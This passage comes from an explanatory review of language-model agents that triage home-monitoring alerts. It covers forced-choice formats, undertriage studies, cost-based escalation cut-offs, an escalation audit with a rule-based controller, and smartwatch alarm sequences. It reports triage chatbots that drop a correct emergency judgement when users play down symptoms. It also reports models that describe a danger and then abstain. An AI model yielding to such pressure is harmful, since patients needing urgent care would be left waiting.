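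The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-5 mini at the time, so the exact rates describe a product from January 2026.

### Did the multiple-choice format cause the errors?

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the test had caused the errors. Patients do not normally ask a chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D, and the test prompt told the model to choose one even if it would normally ask a question first.

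The first version of the paper, from March 2026, attributed the poor results largely to this format. Five models scored 70.1% on 17 new scenarios when they received ordinary patient messages and answered freely, compared with 63.6% with the exam-style prompt. For an asthma emergency, three of the models chose the emergency department in every free answer but in at most 24% of forced ones. These results suggested that people using a chatbot normally would get better advice than the test implied.

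The revised version of October 2026 withdraws that general claim. It adds a second experiment in which six models rated the 60 original vignettes, and this time the free answers were slightly worse (78.7%) than those to the original prompt (81.8%). The best results came from patients' everyday language combined with a forced letter (84.4%). On the four emergency vignettes, the format made a larger difference:

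| Responses choosing the emergency department | Original prompt, letter | Everyday language, free answer | Everyday language, letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with measurements | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 to 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 of 12 | 7 to 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
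| Undertriage rate | 17% | 50% | 21% |

(The ranges show where the two language models that scored the free answers disagreed.)

The 50% figure understates how safe the free answers were, though it appears to repeat the original finding. For symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically advised the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or they couldn't check. Because each answer had to be scored as a single letter, this advice was recorded as C, care within 24 to 48 hours. Of the 48 free answers about emergencies, 34 gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to find out.

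Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the forced letter changed the advice itself or only how it was scored, because each format produced a new response. The three physicians in the original study had agreed that the asthma case needed the emergency department, but the physician who audited a sample disagreed, so part of the dispute is about medicine and has little to do with AI.

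The replication tested models directly rather than the ChatGPT Health product, so it doesn't overturn the original result. It does show that 52% is not a stable error rate for language models. It also shows that the forced choice can't fully explain the errors, since most of the models' forced answers on these emergencies were correct.

A related study suggests where the format has its effect. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of three small open models on the same 60 vignettes. A simple classifier, given the activity from when a model was processing the case description, ranked a random emergency above a random non-emergency at least 95% of the time in both formats. The signal was weaker just before the model produced its letter, so some of the information present in the model may not have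 reached the answer.

The effect on accuracy varied even within one family of models. Compared with free answers, multiple choice lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B by about 17 percentage points and raised that of the larger Gemma 3 12B by 10. These models are much smaller than those in commercial health products, and a model does not necessarily use the information that a classifier can extract from it. But because the effect reversed between the two models, developers have good reason to retest the output format whenever they change the model.

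### A severity field is also a forced choice

An agent can't simply write a careful paragraph about the 74-year-old and leave it there. At some point it has to enter a level that fixed code can act on, as in this invented tool call:

```
{"tool": "set_urgency",
 "arguments": {"patient_id": "P-074",
               "level": "urgent"}}
```

If the allowed values are "emergency", "urgent", "monitor" and "none", the agent is answering the A to D question in another form, so the reassuring result in the March version of the replication does not carry over to agents. A model that gives good advice in prose but picks the wrong letter would be fairly safe as a chatbot, but as an agent it could write that the patient needs help now, enter "urgent" instead of "emergency", and leave the patient waiting until morning.

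The October results are more encouraging for agents, because requiring a letter answer recovered most of the emergency ratings that had appeared to be missing from the free answers. But it did not help in the symptoms-only asthma case, where 10 of 12 answers were still below D. A single level also omits the conditions in the free answers. A patient who reads "Go now if your ketones are high" knows what to check next, but fixed code that receives only "urgent" has no condition to check.

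None of the tests in the replication used an actual tool call. The nearest equivalent is in *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026), which had GPT-5.2 read telephone triage notes and return a structured answer with a care level and a one-sentence reason. The model matched reference answers from nurses' guidelines in only 47% of 566 invented cases. It chose a level that was too urgent in 44% and not urgent enough in 10%. Most of its errors were overtriage, so a forced choice doesn't always push a model towards undertriage.

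Their own system, ALLMTS, gives the model a narrower job:

1. It selects the nursing guideline that fits the patient's main complaint.
2. The model answers each of the guideline's questions with yes or no. Every question belongs to a level of care.
3. A fixed rule picks the most urgent level that has a "yes".

This raised accuracy to 95%. The model reached 90% when it read the selected guideline and chose a level itself, so most of the improvement came from having the right guideline, and only about five percentage points came from replacing the model's choice with a rule. The rule also lets a nurse see which answer produced the level.

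Repeating the question is not a good substitute for giving the model the guideline. GPT-5.2 judged 50 cases ten times without it, using five broader urgency levels. It got 28 cases right every time and 12 wrong every time, so a majority vote over several runs would leave those 12 wrong.

The 95% accuracy probably overstates how well ALLMTS would do on other cases, because the publisher of the guidelines wrote each test case around one of the guidelines' questions. On two outside sets of vignettes, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that many of those vignettes lacked the detail needed to reach a decision using the guidelines.

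Details are normally missing at 02:15, and ALLMTS treats anything the note does not mention as absent. Nobody has asked the 74-year-old about chest pain or confusion, so the system would answer "no" to both questions and could give a low urgency rating because it has too little information.

Another system, TriageMD, avoids this by staying on a question until it gets a clear answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, report that it handled 99% of simulated patient replies correctly, although it chose the right flowchart only 85% of the time. But an unconscious patient cannot answer, so an overnight agent needs an "unknown" option with its own rule for what to do next.

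The severity field could record the same uncertainty. Here is a fuller version of the invented call:

```
{"tool": "set_urgency",
 "arguments": {"patient_id": "P-074",
               "level": "emergency",
               "unknown": ["signal_quality", "patient_awake"],
               "lower_if": "clip refitted and reading near 90"}}
```

A developer could test whether this improves the ratings by giving the same model the same cases and asking for a free-text answer, a level alone, a level after written reasons, and a level with the unknowns listed. Clinicians could then check whether the advice changed and whether the level matched the model's written reasons. The second check would catch an agent that writes "needs help now" but enters only "urgent".

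### Newer models

More recent comparisons generally show better recognition of emergencies, but not for every model or condition. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 50 vignettes in Chinese on 15 August 2026. Half the vignettes were emergencies, and some contained misleading reassurance. The models answered in their own words, and each received every vignette three times. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three other models on respiratory questions, which makes it closer to the 02:10 case.

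| Model | Subject | Emergency or high-risk responses undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Urology | 0 of 75 |
| DeepSeek V4 | Urology | 0 of 75 |
| Qwen 3.8-MAX | Urology | 0 of 75 |
| Ant Afu | Urology | 0 of 75 |
| Kimi 3.0 | Urology | 1 of 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Urology | 5 of 75 |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | Respiratory | 4 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Respiratory | 8 of 50 |
| Grok 4.1 | Respiratory | 11 of 50 |

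The two halves of the table can't be used to rank the models, because no model appears in both and the cases differ. Within the urology study, no two models differed statistically significantly in overall accuracy. Models undertriaged respiratory problems 8% to 22% of the time, so a model that recognises urological emergencies may not do as well with breathlessness.

The urology results also show that a single run can mislead. Each model's three answers agreed for 78% to 96% of the vignettes, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended something other than emergency care at least once for 3 of the 25 emergencies, and an agent that rates each alert only once would sometimes act on such an answer. Across all the models, Cai and colleagues found dangerous errors in 28 of the 900 responses (3.1%), such as advice that could delay care or lead to unsafe self-treatment.

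However, most of the models' triage mistakes were in choosing between an ordinary appointment and staying at home. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, a small study of three systems, reports a similar pattern. All three recognised every case in the highest-risk group, but their overall accuracy was only 70% to 80%. It is better for an emergency agent to be accurate on the most urgent cases than on the others, although errors in the middle levels still matter when a patient is slowly getting worse.

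*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 1,000 cases based on real emergency department records. Adding a conversation between nurse and patient reduced undertriage by about 80%, and the model recognised 94.5% of the most urgent cases. But another language model had written the conversations after being told the correct urgency level and how patients at each level should behave. The most urgent patients, for example, might be barely responsive. The conversations therefore contained strong hints about the correct level, so the test can't show how much a real conversation would help.

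Studies with real patients are rarer and mostly concern tools for choosing the right kind of care. According to *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, undertriage ranged from 2% to 17%, and no study attributed a serious adverse event to the tool. In one study, 53% of the patients whom the tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. The tool may have been wrong about some of them, and others may have ignored the rating or gone elsewhere.

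### Worsening trends

A vignette usually describes a patient at one moment, while home monitoring follows a patient over time. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT Health has trouble judging how an illness is developing, because it recognised emergencies with a classic description but struggled when the danger lay in the illness's course. Only two of their scenarios were of the second kind, which is too few to establish this explanation. They recommend building systems that judge the course of an illness as well as its current state.

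Sentinel provides the most direct evidence that an agent can use a trend. One patient with severe COPD had an oxygen reading of 83%, one percentage point lower than the 74-year-old's. Sentinel rated the reading as an emergency because the patient's oxygen level had been falling for three hours while their heart rate rose. Kim and colleagues report that Sentinel gave lower ratings to similar values in patients whose condition was stable.

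In another case, an 87-year-old had gained more than 5 kg in about two days and had left hospital the day before. The clinicians' vote was "not an issue", but Sentinel rated the weight as urgent because rapid gain can mean fluid is building up. Of the two physicians who later reviewed the case, one agreed with Sentinel and the other called it an emergency.

Looking at a patient's history can also create false alarms. Sentinel rated 105 readings higher than the clinicians' vote did. Two language models sorted these disagreements by cause and attributed 20 to a trend that had worsened over several days and 25 to large swings in blood pressure. Some of the swings led Sentinel to raise the rating of a reading that was normal by then, such as 121/75.

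Kim and colleagues did not run Sentinel without the earlier readings, so the study can't show how much those readings contributed. The personal baseline also used 30 days of history but performed far worse, so access to a trend is not enough if the software interprets it badly.

A more precise test would keep the current reading the same and change only what came before it. For the 74-year-old, three versions might be enough to expose a model that reacts only to the 84%:

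| Readings before 84% at 02:15 | A plausible reference rating |
|---|---|
| Between 83% and 86% every night for a month, with normal breathing for this patient | Prompt review by a clinician, but probably no ambulance |
| 90% at 00:40, then a steady fall with faster breathing | Emergency |
| 90% until 02:14, then a sudden drop next to error codes | Check the sensor and the patient before settling on a level |

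Clinicians would have to set the reference ratings in advance, because the appropriate response depends on the patient's care plan. If the model gave all three versions the same rating, its developers would know that the earlier readings had not affected the rating, even if the model's explanation mentioned them.

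## Choosing between escalating, asking and waiting

Once the agent has rated the 02:15 event, it has to choose whether to escalate, ask a question first, or wait for more readings. A model that reliably recognises danger can still choose badly.

### Recognising danger without acting on it

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 short cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. The model's written answers flagged only 65 of the 144 (45%). Yet a classifier trained on the model's internal activity, like the one Fraile Navarro and colleagues used, ranked hazardous cases above harmless ones 98% of the time.

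The 98% is inflated because a physician invented 132 of the hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished invented text from real text would already score about 83%. Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the model's answers by altering its internal activity. Their best method corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong.

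Larger models show a similar split between their risk estimates and their recommendations. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reused the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health test and asked each model separately how likely the patient was to need emergency care and what the patient should do. The stated probabilities ranked clear emergencies above other cases 95% to 99% of the time. The recommendations varied much more. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies, while GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% but made more unnecessary referrals.

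Yamin and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They conclude that much of the undertriage came from an unstated preference against referring patients. This seems right, but the evidence comes from the same two emergency scenarios as the original test. When textbook and borderline emergencies were included, the ranking figure fell to between 88% and 94%.

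A model can also recognise an emergency and then stop treating it as one. *SIM-UT* (2026) found that, in simulated conversations, triage chatbots correctly identified emergencies such as suspected meningitis in a child, then backed down when the user played down the symptoms without giving new information. In a Kenyan deployment, the chatbot at first held its position in only 2 of 9 such scenarios, but did so in all 9 after revisions.

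Making models readier to act does not by itself ensure that they act correctly. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that, on cancer cases, models had the relevant knowledge but failed to commit to a decision 3.1% to 9.1% of the time. The models that committed most readily often chose the wrong action.

### A cut-off based on the cost of each error

The choice between escalating and not escalating depends on how likely the patient is to need help and how bad each kind of error would be. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, put numbers on the errors in an audit published in October 2026. An agent gains 1 point for each correct decision, loses 1 for an unnecessary escalation and loses 5 for a missed one. If *p* is the probability that the case needs escalation, the expected scores are:

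```
Escalate:         p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1   =  2p − 1
Don't escalate:   (1 − p) × 1 − p × 5   =  1 − 6p

Escalate if 2p − 1 > 1 − 6p, so if p > 2/8 = 25%
```

If a missed escalation loses 10 points, the second line becomes 1 − 11*p* and the cut-off falls to 2/13, or about 15%. An agent that follows this rule will often escalate when, by its own estimate, the patient is probably fine.

Suppose that the steady decline and faster breathing in the 02:15 event give the 74-year-old a 60% chance of needing help. If the reading had instead dropped suddenly next to several error codes, the chance might be 20%. (Both numbers are invented.)

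| Chance that the patient needs help | Score for escalating | Score for not escalating, if a miss costs 5 | Score for not escalating, if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.2 | −2.6 | −5.6 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −0.2 | −1.2 |

If an emergency is 60% likely, the agent should escalate whether the penalty for missing it is 5 or 10. At 20%, it should escalate if the penalty is 10 but not if it is 5.

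The meaning of "five to one" also depends on how correct decisions are scored. Yamin and colleagues count only the penalties for errors and give no points for correct decisions, which puts their cut-offs at 1/6 (17%) and 1/11 (9%). The audit gives a point for a correct decision and takes one away for an unnecessary escalation, so an unnecessary escalation scores 2 points less than a correct decision. A missed escalation scores 6 points less. The audit's 5:1 is therefore equivalent to 3:1, or a cut-off of 25%, in the usual clinical accounting, where the odds at the cut-off equal the ratio of harms. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20%, and who therefore treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. With a 20% chance of needing help, the 74-year-old would get an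 escalation under Yamin and colleagues' 5:1 rule but not under the audit's.

### Choosing the ratio

Medicine does not provide a correct ratio. Zheng and colleagues say that neither of their ratios estimates clinical harm or staffing costs. Yamin and colleagues argue that no ratio is correct everywhere, since the right trade-off may reasonably differ between a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic. It also depends on who is alerted. Waking a patient's daughter unnecessarily does less harm than sending an ambulance unnecessarily, so an agent that can do both needs a lower cut-off for alerting the daughter.

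Emergency services have published targets for error rates, mostly for injuries. According to *Suboptimal prehospital decision-making for referral to alternative levels of care*, American surgeons recommended less than 5% undertriage and 25% to 35% overtriage for trauma patients, but experts who met in 2003 could not agree on an acceptable undertriage rate for ambulance triage in general. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* reports 78% overtriage and 4.6% undertriage at one emergency call centre and notes that there is no agreed standard for judging these rates. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* also found no consensus for remote symptom advice and set its own limits, including 5% for urgent undertriage. For chest pain, most emergency physicians accept missing fewer than 1% of major cardiac events,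 according to *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*. None of these figures directly shows how much worse undertriage is than overtriage, because error rates also depend on the mix of patients.

Which model is better can depend on how much more harm a missed urgent case does than a false alarm. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) scored 11 models on 269 patient messages, 51 of which called for same-day or emergency care. With a short instruction to be safe and action-oriented, GPT-5.5 missed 5 of the 51 and wrongly recommended urgent care for 36 of the others, while Claude Opus 4.7 missed 7 and wrongly recommended it for 18. Judged only on the harm from these errors, Claude Opus 4.7 is the better choice unless a missed case is more than nine times as harmful as a false alarm. Emergencies are much rarer in home monitoring than in this test, so GPT-5.5's extra false alarms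 would count more heavily against it there.

Somebody therefore has to choose the ratio, and should do so before the test. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires developers to declare the costs in advance and have a clinical governance group review them. Otherwise a developer could look at the results first and pick the ratio that makes the product look best.

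Writing the ratio into the prompt may not be enough. In Yamin and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 followed stated ratios closely, Claude Fable 5 adjusted in the right direction but by less than instructed, and GPT-5-mini without reasoning hardly adjusted. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, found something similar on non-medical tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations. Telling a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that an error was four times as bad as escalating only raised its share of correct choices from 62% to 64%, and letting it reason at length did not help. Doing both raised the share to 79%.

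Alternatively, the model could state a probability and fixed code could apply the cut-off. Yamin and colleagues found that most models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning that cases rated at 20%, for example, were not emergencies 20% of the time. An intended cut-off of 25% might therefore have to be set at 10% or 40% for a particular model. The researchers suggest choosing the setting with a modest sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed. This works as long as the model ranks patients well by risk, and a new sample is needed when the model or the patients change.

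### When another question is worth the delay

So far the agent has had two options, but at 20% it would be odd to do nothing. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a rule for when an agent should ask before acting:

```
Net value of a question =  expected score after hearing the answer
                         − expected score of the best action now
                         − cost of asking
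```

A question is useful only if some answer would change what the agent does. Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, diagnosis from a list of 15 diseases, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. They weighed the benefit of asking against the user's time and effort. In an emergency, asking also delays help, which harms only the patients who need it.

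Suppose that the agent asks the 74-year-old to refit the clip. In 90% of emergencies, the reading stays low or nobody responds. The same happens in 15% of other cases, for example because the patient is sound asleep. With invented figures again, and a miss costing 5:

| | 20% chance of need | 60% chance of need |
|---|---|---|
| Best action now, and its score | Don't escalate, −0.2 | Escalate, +0.2 |
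| Chance of need if the reading stays low or nobody responds | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of need if the reading recovers | 3% | 15% |
| Expected score after asking | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Gain from asking, ignoring delay | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Gain if delay costs 1 point in a true emergency | 0.64 | −0.28 |

If the condition is 20% likely, the agent should ask the patient first and escalate if the reading stays low. If it is 60% likely, the agent should escalate without waiting for an answer, though it can ask the patient at the same time. If delay were nearly harmless, asking first would be right in both cases. The agent therefore needs to estimate how fast the condition does harm as well as how likely it is.

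Language models are not good at judging this by themselves. In Hua and colleagues' test, the right response to 74 of the messages was to ask for more information. The models did so only 19% of the time without instructions and 33.5% of the time with them. Their most common error was to recommend an ordinary appointment straight away. These figures depend partly on GPT-5.5, which helped write the cases and classified the models' answers. More reasoning may not help. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications of ambiguous requests as their reasoning effort increased.

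Asking too much is as much of a problem, because an agent may ask a question when it should escalate. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) gives credit for two or three targeted questions before a recommendation, but lets an agent skip extensive questioning when it escalates an emergency. *TeleMedBench* (2026) tells agents to stop asking once they know enough, and lets them check up to four warning signs in a single turn. One message asking about chest pain, confusion and blue lips takes up much less of the 74-year-old's time than three separate messages.

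### The escalation audit

Zheng and colleagues' audit provides the most detailed evidence on how models choose between these actions. They wrote 40 scenarios, ten for each of four tasks: updating notes, answering from supplied evidence, replying to patient messages and handing over triage calls. Each scenario had two wordings and five variants, giving 400 synthetic episodes. The agent had to choose one of four actions (answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate), state its confidence and give a short reason.

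The correct action can differ between variants of the same request. When a patient asks to refill a thyroid prescription, the agent should answer if everything is in order, ask for the dose if it is missing, and escalate if the patient then mentions symptoms of too much thyroid hormone.

Five small open models took the test, the largest with 9.7 billion parameters. The researchers reserved 80 episodes for tuning and reported results on the other 320. The table gives the share of acceptable decisions when the prompt included a safety checklist:

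| Variant | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: complete and unambiguous information | 97% | 91% | 91% | 53% | 70% |
| Missing: a fact needed for the decision is absent | 69% | 28% | 9% | 97% | 44% |
| Stale: an outdated summary appears after newer facts | 94% | 94% | 91% | 42% | 61% |
| Conflict: sources disagree, or the patient plays down worrying findings | 78% | 12% | 0% | 84% | 41% |
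| Late risk: a warning sign arrives after the request | 88% | 81% | 5% | 78% | 19% |

The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 97% on clean episodes, 78% when information conflicted and 69% when a fact was missing. Outdated summaries had little effect on its score. Gemma did poorly on clean episodes and best on those with missing information because it tended to ask questions, whether or not a question was the right response.

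Of the 100 test episodes that required escalation, the models missed between 32 and 97. Qwen3-1.7B mostly answered as though nothing was wrong. Llama asked for clarification in 70 episodes and escalated in 10. Qwen3.5-9B, which missed the fewest, asked a question in 29 and answered directly in 3. The models often named the danger in their written reasons. Gemma, for example, received conflicting potassium results, one of them dangerously high. It correctly described the risk, then abstained with 95% confidence.

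Under the 5:1 scoring, an agent that escalated every episode would average −0.375 points. Qwen3-1.7B and Llama scored lower, at −0.82 and −0.69.

### Stated confidence and safety prompts

The audit gives little support for escalating whenever a model reports low confidence. Average stated confidence was between 83% and 95% and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. Its ability to distinguish the two ranged from no better than chance (48%) to moderately useful (77%). When Zheng and colleagues tuned a rule based on confidence alone, the best version changed none of the models' actions.

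DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models were overconfident in 66% of their comparisons, and that averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%, but its estimates for individual sets of cases ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

This appears to contradict Yamin and colleagues, whose models gave probabilities that ranked patients very well, but the models were asked different questions. An agent that reports 95% confidence may be 95% sure that asking for clarification is the right move, which does not measure how likely the patient is to need help. The cut-off requires the probability that the patient needs help, so the agent's output should have a field for it in addition to one called "confidence". Yamin and colleagues also tested much stronger models, so the wording of the question may explain only part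 of the difference.

The safety checklist included instructions to look for missing, outdated and conflicting information, and a warning that missed escalations do more harm than unnecessary ones. With the checklist, Qwen3.5-9B's missed escalations fell from 48 to 32, but Gemma's rose from 36 to 48 because it asked for clarification in cases it had previously escalated. A developer who adds a sentence about safety to a prompt needs to rerun the test, because it may make the agent choose a different cautious action from the one intended.

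### A rule-based controller

Zheng and colleagues also built a controller in fixed code that checks the model's choice. It searches the episode's text for three kinds of phrase, which indicate a conflict, missing information or a danger sign, and adds up a risk score:

```
risk = w1 × (1 − confidence) + w2 × conflict
     + w3 × missing + w4 × danger sign
```

Each of the last three terms is 1 if the code finds a matching phrase and 0 if not. If the total is above an upper threshold, the controller escalates regardless of what the model chose. If the total is between a lower threshold and the upper one, and the model chose to answer, the controller has it ask a question instead. Otherwise the controller keeps the model's choice, so it can add caution but never cancel an escalation. The researchers chose the weights and thresholds that gave the best 5:1 score on the 80 tuning episodes.

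| Model | Missed, neutral prompt (of 100) | Missed, safety checklist (of 100) | Missed, checklist and controller (of 100) | Unnecessary, checklist and controller (of 220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 32 | 24 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 46 | 16 | 38 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98 | 97 | 16 | 34 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 36 | 48 | 12 | 37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90 | 90 | 16 | 34 |

With the controller, the models missed far fewer escalations but made more unnecessary ones. Without it, no model made more than about four unnecessary escalations. The 5:1 score improved for every model. Removing the confidence term did no harm and improved the result for Qwen3.5-9B. That model gained least from the controller, and its gain disappeared when the researchers counted only the episodes with a single acceptable action.

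The controller then failed a test of its vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues wrote 30 phrases that triggered the detectors and 30 paraphrases, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath". The detectors recognised all of the original phrases and none of the paraphrases. They also raised false alarms, in one case detecting a numb arm in the words "pharmacy, lot number". The researchers chose paraphrases that avoided the detectors' patterns, so this result does not estimate how often the controller would fail on real messages. It does show that the gains depended on rules written by someone who knew the wording of the test. A method that compares meanings instead of exact phrases recognised 90% of the paraphrased danger signs but only 30% of the phrases for missing information.

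Sensor data partly avoids this problem. When the event for the 74-year-old contains `"signal_quality": "unknown"`, fixed code can check for that exact value without having to account for synonyms. Such rules are much safer on structured fields than on what the patient or a relative says.

The audit's miss rates are not reliable estimates for current commercial agents. It tested no frontier model, and its 320 test episodes come from only 32 scenarios. One author decided the correct actions and no clinician checked them, although the same four researchers' protocol (Yao and colleagues) calls for two qualified annotators and a third to settle disagreements. The paired design is more useful than the rates, because developers can take a case their own agent handles well, remove a fact or add a contradiction, and see whether the agent changes its action as it should.

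### Tracking concern over time

The cut-off treats each decision separately, but an agent that decides to wait at 02:15 will face the same patient at 02:20. *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2026) describes a score that carries concern forward from one hour to the next. Every hour, fixed rules convert a hospital patient's vital signs, mental state and urine output into an "escalation pressure" between 0 and 1. The system monitors the patient more closely from 0.4 and escalates from 0.6. A language model writes only the accompanying notes.

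One study compared a version without memory with two that blend each new assessment with earlier ones. The simpler of the two gives the new assessment 30% of the weight and the previous state 70%. On synthetic patients, this reduced the average largest hourly jump in pressure to escalate from 0.38 to 0.13, while the timing of escalation was similar. Staff could therefore see concern build before the alarm, whereas it tended to jump in the version without memory.

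Smoothing slows the response when a patient deteriorates suddenly. If the unsmoothed pressure went from 0 to 0.8 and stayed there, the simpler version would need four updates to pass 0.6, which is four hours on this schedule and far too slow for falling oxygen. The more elaborate version is meant to respond faster to worsening than to recovery, but its equations, as written, apply the same faster setting when vital signs improve as when they decline.

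The decision for the 74-year-old also depends heavily on how the system scores the readings. An oxygen level below 94% and a breathing rate above 22 give a pressure of 0.4 if mental state and urine output count as normal. Without memory, the system would therefore monitor the patient more closely but never escalate, however long the readings stayed the same. It would also give the same score at 93% oxygen as at 84%. A longer or deeper fall in oxygen should raise the estimated chance that this patient needs help, and the agent should compare that estimate with the cut-off again each time it decides to wait.

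## Checking with the user before calling for help

The agent needs a rule for every reply the 74-year-old might give, and for no reply, whether it questions them before escalating or while escalating. Smartwatches already follow such rules, and their makers publish them.

### An alarm, a countdown and a call

The existing product closest to the 02:10 case is Breathing Emergency Detection, which Google offers on its Pixel Watch in several European countries. Rudrapatna and Gadh (2026), in *How your Pixel Watch steps in if you stop breathing*, describe what happens when the watch detects a dangerous drop in blood oxygen:

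1. The watch vibrates strongly and shows a full-screen notification, which the wearer can dismiss.
2. If the wearer doesn't dismiss it, the watch sounds an alarm and starts a 30-second countdown.
3. If the countdown ends without a response, the watch or the connected phone calls emergency services.
4. An automated voice tells the operator that the watch detected a breathing emergency and that the wearer isn't responding. It also gives the location.
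5. Any emergency contacts on file get a message that the wearer may need help.

The 74-year-old couldn't rely on this feature. It stops detecting emergencies once the wearer has been asleep for 30 minutes, to prevent false alarms from sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing during sleep). Google also doesn't intend it for people whose respiratory conditions keep their oxygen chronically low. These exclusions make sense for a consumer product, but they rule out many of the people most likely to have low oxygen at night.

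Two older features use a similar sequence but treat movement differently, according to the instructions from Google and Apple:

| | Google's Loss of Pulse Detection | Apple's Fall Detection |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | Vibration and a notification for 15 seconds | Taps on the wrist, an alarm and a notification |
| Effect of movement | Cancels the first prompt but not the countdown | Prevents the automatic call |
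| Countdown | 20 seconds | 30 seconds, after about a minute without movement |
| To cancel the countdown | Tap the X | Tap "Cancel" |

Someone in cardiac arrest cannot move deliberately, so movement during the first prompt is good evidence of a false alarm. By the countdown, movement could also come from a bystander shaking the wearer, so it makes sense to require a tap.

Movement is much less reassuring after a fall. A person with a head injury may be able to move an arm but not find the right button, and Apple's watch would keep waiting for an answer. Much the same is true of low oxygen, because a breathless patient may be restless. An agent monitoring the 74-year-old should not treat movement as a cancellation.

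### What silence means

Silence is evidence of an emergency only if a person who was fine would probably have answered. In terms of odds:

```
Odds after silence = odds before
                     × chance of silence in an emergency
                     ÷ chance of silence otherwise
```

Suppose that every alert starts with a 20% chance of being an emergency, which is odds of 0.25. With invented figures for the chance of silence:

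| Situation | Silent in an emergency | Silent otherwise | Chance of an emergency after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard fall, loud alarm | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| Asleep, vibration only | 95% | 80% | 23% |
| Asleep, loud alarm and a phone call | 70% | 15% | 54% |
| Device off the wrist, vibration only | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Under the 25% cut-off from the escalation audit, a sleeping patient's silence would justify escalating after a loud alarm and a phone call, but not after a vibration. So the agent should try hard to wake the patient before it treats silence as evidence of an emergency. If the 74-year-old takes out hearing aids at night, silence is weaker evidence even after a loud alarm. The monitoring service could test the alarm one night during setup to see whether it wakes the patient.

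When the device is off the body, neither the patient's silence nor the readings provide information about the patient's condition. Apple's watch therefore calls automatically only if its Wrist Detection setting is on. Google's watch also checks that someone is wearing it, but according to its instructions, it can wrongly detect that it is still on the wrist after the wearer takes it off. Sleeping on an arm can also cause a false alert. If an oximeter has come off, the agent should try to reach the patient through another device, such as a bedside speaker, and report that monitoring has stopped rather than record that the patient is fine.

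### Five possible outcomes

For the 74-year-old, reasonable rules might look like this:

| Outcome | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms | "I can't get my breath" | Escalate immediately, and ask further questions only while help is on its way |
| Cancels | Taps "I'm OK" | Stop the countdown and check the oxygen again within minutes |
| Gives a confused answer | "Tell him the bus is here" | Repeat one simple question, then escalate |
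| Plays the symptoms down | "It's always like this at night" | Check the claim against earlier readings |
| Does not respond | Silence | Try a louder alarm and a second device, then escalate when the countdown ends |

Confusion needs its own rule because low oxygen and high carbon dioxide can both cause it. Software that accepts only "yes" or "no" might treat a confused answer as invalid input and keep asking, even though the answer is a danger sign. Repeating the question once is worthwhile because the patient may only be half asleep, or the speech recognition may have failed.

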